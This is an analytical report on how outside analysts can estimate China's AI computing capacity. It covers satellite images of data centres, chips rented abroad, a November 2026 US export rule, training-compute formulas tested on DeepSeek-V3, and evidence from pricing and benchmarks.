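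Adding up published speeds also treats a cluster of 10,000 linked chips the same as 10,000 chips scattered among small local data centres, although the scattered chips are much less useful for training a large model. Local governments that want to look successful may have reason to report capacity that is idle or unfinished.

Changes in the total might still be informative, since a large influx should eventually raise it. But officials would need to use the same precision and count the same kinds of data centre each time. If they began to include existing data centres that they had previously left out, the total would jump even with no new chips entering the country.

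## Data centres in China and rented capacity abroad

China's official computing totals may include idle or unfinished halls, but outside analysts can examine the larger data centres. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres and finds candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation linking the site to the grid. In China, the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, but the cables coming out of the building are still visible.

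The researchers then turn what they see into compute.

1. They estimate how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans, and multiply by the number of units. Some of that heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so they divide by an allowance for it. The result is the IT power, the power available to the computers themselves.
2. They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other IT equipment, which makes about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt (MW) supports about 690 H100s.
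3. They convert the number of chips to H100e.

Estimates of a data centre's power based on its cooling equipment can be fairly accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, an estimate based on seven cooling towers gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The error can be much larger if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

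American permits for diesel generators list the number of generators and the capacity of each, so analysts can use them to make a second estimate of a data centre's power. Permits are harder to find in many other countries, and construction plans change everywhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends using images as an independent check on permits and company statements. For sites in China, analysts often start with the images instead, then look for an official notice to confirm a date.

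### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, suits this method well because Huawei makes its own AI chips, so there is little doubt about whose chips are inside. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used high-resolution images of the campus's three zones. They left out the northern buildings as unlikely to hold powerful AI servers, because those had far fewer cooling towers than the others. The four remaining buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

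Three of those four buildings seemed to be running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving because the satellite records each colour at a different moment. The fourth building showed no sign of activity. A local government notice suggested builders had finished it around 23 September, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing the servers.

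To account for empty racks, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) then multiplied each building's capacity by the share of racks that data centres in the surrounding development zone reportedly fill, about 76%. This left 170 MW for the three running buildings.

Cottier and Bye worked out which chips were using that power from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e, so the total came to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

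Uncertainty about power explains only part of that interval. If Epoch AI's usual power error were the only one, the 90% interval would be roughly 53,000 to 125,000. The rest must come from uncertainty about the chips' speed, their power needs and the share of racks in use. That share is an average for the whole zone, and Huawei's flagship site could easily be fuller or emptier than its neighbours.

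Cottier and Bye checked their result against Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would hold about 11% of them, which is plausible. But this is not an independent check on Chinese chip production, because Cottier and Bye used the same sales estimates to decide which chips to assume were in the buildings.

The comparison with Colossus 2, the world's largest known AI data centre, also depends on the date. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated that it had 1,112,000 H100e and 946 MW in August, which means Horinger had 7% as much compute. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers that figure to about 5.5%. Horinger had 18% as much power as Colossus 2 in August but only 7% as much compute, because Colossus 2's Nvidia chips perform about two and a half times as many operations per megawatt as Horinger's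 chips.

### What images cannot show

At most sites the type of chip is a guess, and the guess matters more than the error in the power estimate. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, has 169 MW of IT power, almost the same as Horinger. But Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates its capacity at only 32,000 H100e, because it assumes that the site uses H20s. The table shows how much computing capacity 170 MW would support with other chips, using the power needs implied by Epoch AI's estimates.

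| Chips installed | H100e per MW | H100e at 170 MW |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 190 | 32,000 |
| Mostly Ascend 910C | 480 | 81,000 |
| H100 or H200 | 690 | 117,000 |
| B300 (Blackwell generation) | 1,300 | 220,000 |

If Alibaba replaced its H20s at Zhangbei with H200s, the site's compute would more than triple, but satellite images would probably show no change. New chips could also go into empty racks. If Horinger's occupancy really is 76%, its three running buildings have about 54 MW to spare, enough for some 37,000 H200s.

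Images are better at showing whether a site is running, though the evidence is patchy. In December 2025, some chillers at Zhangbei had snow in their fan holes, which warm air from a working chiller would have melted. Epoch AI still counts all six buildings as operational from January 2026 because it expected the owner to finish the work soon. Half of the site's estimated compute depends on that expectation. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether chillers are running. Epoch AI used drone images for Colossus 2 and a large site in Malaysia, but lists none among its evidence for Horinger or Zhangbei.

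Local electricity statistics are another check. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that internet data services in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85.2% on a year earlier. That is an average of about 920 MW, roughly 420 MW more than in the first half of 2025.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus in Ulanqab with 221 MW of IT power, all of which came into use after June 2025. With cooling and other overheads, the campus could draw about 310 MW. Data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity, so it would account for roughly half of the city's increase. This supports the view that many of Ulanqab's new halls are working, although the city had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025 and the statistics don't separate them. The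 statistics also include ordinary servers and don't show which type of chip is in use.

Small sites are a bigger problem. The 600,000 H200s that Reuters located in Hong Kong would need nearly 900 MW, about five times Horinger's current IT power. Analysts would have a good chance of noticing a single site built for all of them. But 10,000 H200s, the number that several Chinese internet companies had each reportedly obtained, need only about 15 MW. Epoch AI (2026) warns that sites under 100 MW are harder to find and can add up to a lot of power. Sixty clusters of 10,000 chips in existing buildings might not appear in any satellite-based count. They would be less useful than one large site for training a single model, but they would work well for running trained models.

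### How much of China the datasets cover

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to list individual systems, with a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. It included any system that, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system, a threshold equal to about 2,000 H100s by March 2025. The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China 15%, but the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

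How well Pilz and colleagues covered China depends on the measure. They found only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China (the A800, H800 and H20), compared with 20–37% of all H100s. But when they compared their Chinese total with an estimate of the country's computing power from the market research firm IDC, they seemed to have captured 10–20% of it, similar to their share for the United States.

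Both figures could be right if the Chinese entries consist mostly of older Nvidia chips, domestic chips and systems with no reported chip type. In that case the dataset misses nearly all the hardware that Chinese internet companies bought from Nvidia in 2023 and 2024, and purchases like these could produce an influx. IDC's total may also have been too low. If it left out smuggled chips, for example, the true coverage would be below 10–20%.

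Pilz and colleagues had Chinese speakers on the project, but official announcements often omitted the type and number of chips. Many gave a performance figure without stating the numerical precision, an ambiguity that also affects the national total. Some combined several data centres in one computing zone, or gave a number of server racks that couldn't easily be converted into chips.

Owners also have good reason to disclose little about their systems. Announcements of Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American sanctions, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a worldwide ranking of supercomputers. The number of Chinese systems that Pilz and colleagues found per year fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose again in 2024. A dataset like this could therefore show a surge in Chinese compute only because owners disclosed more.

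Satellite images of individual sites have since helped fill some of the gaps. Epoch AI's database now has 99 data centres, mostly in the United States, and covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Its coverage of China is probably much lower. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger, Zhangbei and the Ulanqab campus together held about 158,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or about 8% of the roughly two million that its figures imply for the whole country.

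The search has been more useful for ruling out very large data centres. Cottier and Bye looked broadly across China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: the one in Ulanqab, with an estimated 123,000 H100e, and another Huawei site at Wuhu. A Chinese counterpart to Colossus 2 would need hundreds of megawatts even with the best Nvidia chips, so it would be hard to miss. China probably didn't have one by late 2026, however many chips it had in total.

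### Rented compute

A Chinese developer can still use a site of that kind in another country. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, with 473 MW of IT power and an estimated 584,000 H100e. That is about seven times Horinger's compute and not far below Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown and does not name a user.

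The estimate is somewhat uncertain because more than half of it comes from four buildings that were not quite finished in April 2026. Epoch AI assumed they would take six months to complete and bring to full capacity, so it has counted them since October. But even the 282,000 H100e in the earlier buildings would add 14% to China's stock if Chinese developers rented all of it.

There is plenty of evidence that Chinese companies use data centres in Malaysia. In the best-known example, engineers flew there in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. Flying that much data can be quicker than sending it over a network, and it avoids a huge transfer that someone might notice. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* reports that both American and Chinese technology companies see Johor as a prime location, and names ByteDance among those at a technology park where a textile complex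 stood in 2020. This evidence does not show how many chips Chinese companies use in Malaysia.

Estimates of the total are few and hard to check. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts China's use of foreign cloud computing at about one million H100e in 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk had also attributed about a million H100e to rented chips, but it is unclear whether the two estimates have separate origins, and they corroborate each other only if they do.

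The 2.8 million H100e projected for 2027 would come from foreign clouds alone, whereas ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimates China's total from all sources at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e, based on both supply and demand. Reaching the projection would take nearly five sites the size of Nusajaya, all serving only Chinese customers. That was not impossible in October 2026, given how fast such sites were growing, but the projection predates the American rule that took effect the following month.

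ChinaTalk's range also looks too narrow. It spans only 300,000 H100e, although about a million of the total comes from rented chips, the part its author trusts least. If the true amount of rented compute were half or double the estimate, the total would fall by about 500,000 or rise by about a million.

The uncertainty is this large because only the providers and their customers know how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent abroad, and they rarely disclose it. Cloud contracts are often secret even between American companies. A provider may also rent the same servers to a Chinese developer one month and to someone else the next. Ownership records don't show these rentals, since the chips still belong to the provider. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That share would not change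 if they doubled the amount they rented.

Inspectors can count the chips at a site, as Nvidia did at Megaspeed, but a count doesn't identify whose jobs the chips are running. The US government hasn't published a figure for remote access either. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not quantify the practice when it announced new restrictions on it.

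### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) says those restrictions are meant to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around export controls by renting computing power in third countries. The rule, in force since 19 November, applies to anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, knowing that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. A Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

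Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers, which would use little more than one megawatt. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to identify from satellite images.

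Capacity in data centres that operate as a linked whole counts together towards the limit, so providers can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. The rule also applies if a provider finds a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. Separate sites with fewer than 760 H100s each would fall outside the rule, but they would be poorly suited to training a large model.

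The November rule also applies to existing arrangements, although in May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had said that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop their ongoing activities. Operators already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or risk being cut off from future chip exports. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it may not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in an American data centre.

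The licence applications could be the most useful result for analysts. Each application should link a data centre to its Chinese customers and the amount of compute they use, which images and trade records don't show. But BIS doesn't normally publish applications, so American officials would learn much more than anyone else. The same applies to the reports that exporters must file when they use an exemption for American-owned data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries that now need licences.

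BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, and operators who object to the threshold may say how much business they would lose. Listed companies may also have to warn their investors. If large data halls in Johor then look idle in satellite images, or their owners start advertising spare capacity, that would roughly indicate how much the Chinese customers had been using.

A lack of licences would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that Chinese customers had left or that they were renting through companies with no visible link to China. The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and after November a customer has a strong reason to conceal its ownership.

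The rule's effect on Chinese AI models will be hard to separate from the effects of other restrictions. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Washington and American AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) in the same month. If Chinese developers release new models more slowly in 2027, any of these measures could be the reason.

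## Estimating compute from released models

A released model is evidence of the computing power used to train it, wherever the chips were. Training it takes the same number of operations in Shanghai as on rented servers in Johor. Anyone can estimate that number if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text.

### Two formulas, tested on DeepSeek-V3

One formula starts from the model and the other from the hardware:

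- training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, the chips do two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, so only the parameters in that part, called active parameters, count.

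Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips often wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for language models. Developers rarely report it, and Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in a study of how training compute has grown.

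DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good test because its developer published nearly all the inputs to both formulas. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The model formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours, of which 2.664 million went on pretraining, the stage that processes the 14.8 trillion tokens. An H800 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the pretraining hours would amount to about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed. The two formulas agree if utilisation was 35%, which is well within the normal range.

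The table shows how the result changes with other reasonable and unreasonable choices.

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek's own figure for operations per token × tokens | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining hours at 30–50% of 16-bit peak speed | 2.8–4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining hours at 30–50% of 8-bit peak speed | 5.7–9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 × all parameters × tokens | 60 × 10²⁴ |

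A later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives a figure of 250 billion operations per token. This is 13% higher than the formula's figure, probably because the formula omits the operations that relate tokens to one another. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also comes close, using a rule of thumb for how much text a model of this size needs to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours.

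The 8-bit row can mislead an analyst who works only from the hardware. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can in theory process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the run achieved only about 17% of that higher speed. An analyst who assumed ordinary utilisation would overestimate the compute by a factor of about two to three. Counting all the parameters instead of only the active ones would make the estimate 18 times too high.

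The agreement between the formulas is also a partial check on DeepSeek's honesty. If the pretraining took 50% more chip-hours than DeepSeek reported, utilisation was 23%, which is poor but believable for chips with deliberately slowed links. If it took three times as many, utilisation was 12%, which is hard to believe. But outsiders can count only the parameters in the published model, not the training tokens, so the formulas would still agree if DeepSeek had understated its tokens and its hours by the same proportion.

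### What the training figure leaves out

DeepSeek pretrained V3 in about 54 days on 2,048 H800s, about 0.1% of China's estimated stock of two million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The same run would take 11 days on 10,000 H200s. Training compute depends on both the number of chips and how long they ran, so an analyst needs to know the length of a run to estimate how many chips it used.

The 2.788 million hours cover only the final version. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research, its experiments on designs and data, and presumably any abandoned attempts. In one experiment described in the report, DeepSeek tested 8-bit training by training a model about the size of V3's predecessor, V2, on roughly a trillion tokens and comparing it with a 16-bit version. At the 155 billion operations per token that Zhao and colleagues give for V2, those two runs together used about 8% as much compute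 as training V3 itself.

DeepSeek reported only 5,000 GPU hours for training V3 after pretraining, or 0.2% of the total. During this stage, it transferred reasoning skills to V3 from one of its R1 models. The reported hours presumably don't include that R1 model's own training, and they exclude any training DeepSeek did on V3 after publishing the report. Analysts can therefore accept the V3 figures and still disagree about how many chips DeepSeek had in total.

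### Models that disclose less

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights (the trained parameters) early the next month, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). An analyst who knew only that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters might assume that between 2% and 6% of them were active (the share in DeepSeek-V3 is 5.5%) and that the model trained on 15 to 50 trillion tokens. Pretraining would then have taken between 5 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a tenfold range. The analyst could work out the number of active parameters from the published weights, but not the number of training tokens, so the range would narrow only to about threefold.

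Analysts often estimate a missing token count by assuming a fixed number of tokens per parameter, commonly 20. For DeepSeek-V3, this gives 13.4 trillion tokens when applied to all the parameters, which is close to the true figure, but only 0.7 trillion when applied to the active ones. The method also magnifies errors when the parameter count is itself a guess. If that guess is double the true number, the compute estimate will be four times too high.

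Even exact figures for K3.1 Pro's parameters and pretraining tokens would not reveal how much more compute it used than the earlier Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", so the pretraining formula gives the same answer for both. Most of the extra compute went on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

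Reinforcement learning takes about two operations per active parameter for every token the model writes, and about six more if training then uses that token. An outsider would need to know how many tokens the model wrote across hundreds of types of task. Memory speed usually limits how fast chips can write tokens, as Zhao and colleagues explain, so a given number of operations would occupy more chips, or the same chips for longer, than in pretraining.

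Compute is even harder to estimate for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched in November 2026, because Alibaba did not release the weights, as Bloomberg reported. The hardware formula can still give an upper limit for a model like this. Running for three months at DeepSeek-V3's utilisation, 10,000 H200s could do about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, eight times what V3 needed. But this doesn't help detect an influx, because the analyst must already know the number of chips.

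### Clues from how companies serve their models

Once a model is public, its developer needs chips to answer users. If analysts know how many tokens the developer serves per hour, they can estimate the number of chips needed by dividing by the tokens one chip can process per hour. ChinaTalk uses 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. At that rate, serving a customer who uses a trillion tokens a year takes about 140 H100e running continuously.

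The rate varies enormously between models, and prices indicate how much. 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, compares the price of a million input plus a million output tokens. K3.1 Pro costs $12, while small "Flash" models from DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, cost $0.75 off-peak. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for an H800, a chip has to process more than 5 million tokens an hour to cover its cost at $0.75, nearly seven times ChinaTalk's rate. Unless the developers are selling at a loss, we can infer little about a Chinese company's chips from a report that it serves a trillion tokens a day until we know which models it serves.

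The speed of a model's output can help identify the type of chip it runs on. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 can generate at most about 67 tokens per second per user on chips linked by a 400-gigabit network. The theoretical limit is about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, which joins 72 Blackwell chips with much faster links. So a Chinese service that cheaply ran a similar model at several hundred tokens per second per user would probably be using newer hardware.

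A smaller difference in speed is poor evidence, because the limit of 67 assumes that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and would double if each chip handled 16. 邹 (2026), in *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot also sells a version of K3.1 Pro that is two to three times as fast and costs twice as much. Moonshot could offer that version on its existing chips by serving fewer users on each.

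Shortages of computing power show up as usage limits and higher prices. DeepSeek doubles the price of its Flash model at busy times, and some K3.1 Pro users complained that a single 3D-modelling task had used up their allowance. But a company with plenty of chips might also charge more at busy times, and shortages are not specific to China. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply worldwide.

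A change in prices would be more useful for spotting an influx. Moonshot's annualised revenue reportedly rose from $300 million in June 2026 to more than $1 billion in August. In October it charged about a third less for K3.1 Pro than for K3, although the two models are the same size. Moonshot may have obtained more chips, but it may instead have made its software more efficient or accepted lower profits because its competitors were so much cheaper.

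### ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate

In April 2026 ChinaTalk tried to work out China's whole stock of AI chips from what people there use AI for.

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses of finished models keep about 237,000 H100e running at any moment.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and providers keep spare capacity for peaks. The work in step 1 therefore needs about 431,000 H100e.
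3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters work for four months a year, at 80% utilisation, this needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. The minimum is therefore about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are operating at a given moment, since others are in transit, newly installed, idle between training runs or in reserve. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e.

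The 20% in the last step affects the total more than any other input, and it is based on conversations and the range other people use. ChinaTalk's own range of 10–30% gives a total of 1.9 million to 5.6 million H100e.

ChinaTalk also seems to misapply the 20%. It is supposed to be the share of chips operating at a given moment, but the 558,000 H100e already include chips that are idle at night or between training runs. The number operating is 237,000 plus an average of about 34,000 for training, or 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half of ChinaTalk's answer. To get 2.8 million, only about 10% of China's chips would have to be operating at any time.

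Even 20% looks low for a country so short of chips that Tencent spent less than planned and dealers tripled their prices for H200 servers, since companies facing such a shortage have every reason to use the chips they have. ChinaTalk's demand-side figure was very close to its separate count of supply, but so much depends on the 20% that the match only weakly supports either figure.

The demand estimates are also rough, and the later steps magnify any error in them. ChinaTalk divides by 55% and then by 20%, so each additional H100e of everyday use adds about nine H100e to the total.

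Business use is the largest category, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk started from OpenAI's statement that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and roughly 9,000 used more than 10 billion, which implies at least 41,000 H100e. It then guessed how much the other American providers added and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. ChinaTalk thinks the true figure could be from 20,000 to 70,000, which would make the final total up to 270,000 lower or 180,000 higher.

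Recommendation feeds, surveillance, military use and other hard-to-measure activities make up another 75,000 H100e, nearly a third of everyday use. ChinaTalk is least confident about the 45,000 for surveillance and military work. Many recommendation systems also run on specialised chips that are very different from an H100.

The figure for casual users doesn't fit the rest of the calculation. ChinaTalk assumes 300 million people each use about 1,000 tokens a day, and says this takes about 1,000 H100e. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, it would take about 16,000. Casual questions may well go to much smaller models, which would explain the difference. If they don't, the final total rises by more than 130,000.

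For training, ChinaTalk took the GPU hours DeepSeek reported for V3, added 50% for likely underreporting, and scaled the result up to cover other companies, other types of model and failed experiments. The total, 298 million GPU hours, equals about 70 V3 training runs, each counted with the extra 50%. That seems plausible, but the estimate rests on one unusually efficient model from 2024.

This method would also be very unlikely to reveal an influx, because new chips don't affect the estimate until someone uses them. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong entered the mainland and sat in warehouses, ChinaTalk's 20% should fall to about 16%, well inside the range it already considers plausible. If Chinese companies used more rented chips abroad, the estimate would rise even with no new chips entering the country.

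### Why strong scores are weak evidence

Test scores are the most visible sign of a better model, but they can rise for several reasons that don't require more chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes scores easier to compare by putting models tested on different benchmarks on a single capability scale.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute. At that rate, less than five months of algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling a developer's chips.

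Distillation, or training on a better model's outputs, can also raise scores. DeepSeek reports that the reasoning skills V3 gained from R1 notably improved its performance, and V3's entire post-training took 0.2% of its total GPU hours. When the better model belongs to another company, most of the computing behind the improvement took place on that company's chips.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores a lot without any new pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text) but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored only 137, so ranking the two models' pretraining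 by their scores would give the wrong order.

K3.1 Pro is a Chinese example. It scored about 55 on an independent index 99 days after K3's release, compared with about 44 for K3, with no new pretraining. Moonshot used more compute for reinforcement learning than before, so the improvement doesn't rule out new chips, but the company may instead have moved chips over from pretraining.

### Anthropic's disclosure

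Outside estimates of the compute used for American models have often been too high, which affects how people judge Chinese ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, gives the pretraining losses of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this total includes reinforcement learning. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate the compute Anthropic needs, and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

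A reply in the same discussion shows how an estimate can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about training compute, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, partly by working backwards from Anthropic's prices and profit margins. After the disclosure, he lowered these assumptions to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two, but together the changes cut the estimate to about a quarter. His estimate of the number of chips only halved, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he now thought Anthropic had used slower 16-bit arithmetic.

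A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take three months on about 37,000 H100s at DeepSeek-V3's utilisation. That many chips is less than 2% of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. A developer would need that many good chips linked together in one place, which most Chinese companies probably don't have. But China as a whole had enough chips for a run of this size long before any H200s piled up in Hong Kong.

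The disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and Nesov thinks they probably did. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a Chinese developer might need more compute for the same result. Even with three times as much compute, the run would need only about 6% of China's stock.

An influx of chips could help a Chinese developer a great deal without ever appearing as a larger training run, because the final run can be a small share of a developer's spending on compute. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million, less than 2% of that bill. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but some pays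 for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

### What to look for across several models

A strong Chinese release should therefore raise an analyst's estimate of the chance of an influx only slightly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. These similar scores do not show that Moonshot had about as much compute as Anthropic, let alone as much as outsiders used to think Anthropic had. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an influx at 20% and thinks a release this strong is one and a half times as likely after an influx as without one. The release should then raise the estimate to only 27%.

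Active parameters and training tokens would be better evidence of new chips than benchmark scores. Better algorithms spread between companies, so several Chinese models could score higher at the same time without any new chips. A better algorithm normally lets a developer get the same result with less compute, so if several developers trained models with far more active parameters on far more tokens within a few months of each other, additional chips would be a more likely explanation.

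Analysts would also need to check how long the runs took, because a developer can triple its training compute by running the same chips for six months instead of two. A developer could also move chips from serving customers to training, in which case prices should rise or usage limits should tighten. The most convincing evidence of new chips would be larger training runs at several companies, lasting no longer than before, while those companies served more users at lower prices. More efficient software could still produce some of these changes, but probably not all of them at once.

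Moonshot's next flagship model could be an early test, since 虎嗅网 reports that the company plans to increase the number of parameters again. If only Moonshot trains a much larger model, it may have bought or rented more chips, or moved chips from other work. If DeepSeek and Alibaba also train much larger models within a few months and none of the three raises its prices, an influx of chips becomes much more likely.

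## Legal sales since the reopening of the Chinese market

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, so outside analysts knew months ahead which chip to look for, roughly what it cost and who was likely to buy it. That makes the sales since then a good test of whether public evidence can track an inflow. So far it mostly hasn't tracked this one, and nearly every figure has come from officials or anonymous sources.

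### Two permissions and five numbers

Every H200 bound for mainland China needs an American export licence and Chinese import approval. To get the licence, the exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The 25% fee comes to $5,500 on a $22,000 chip. The US government has cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

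The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, decides on each purchase separately. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes the result as a months-long blockade of orders.

Because of these steps, the numbers of chips licensed, ordered, produced, shipped and delivered can all be very different.

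- **Licensed.** About ten Chinese companies had American licences by May 2026, which at 100,000 chips each would allow up to a million H200s. The cap of half of American sales allows about 900,000, according to a CNAS estimate cited in *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The licences may therefore add up to more than Nvidia can legally ship.
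- **Ordered.** A company may order less than its licence allows, or more than it expects to receive.
- **Produced.** Nvidia can build chips before it has permission to sell them. The forum post mentions reports that it had 700,000 H200s in inventory in January 2026, months before the first deliveries.
- **Shipped.** A chip can be shipped to Hong Kong without crossing the mainland's customs border.
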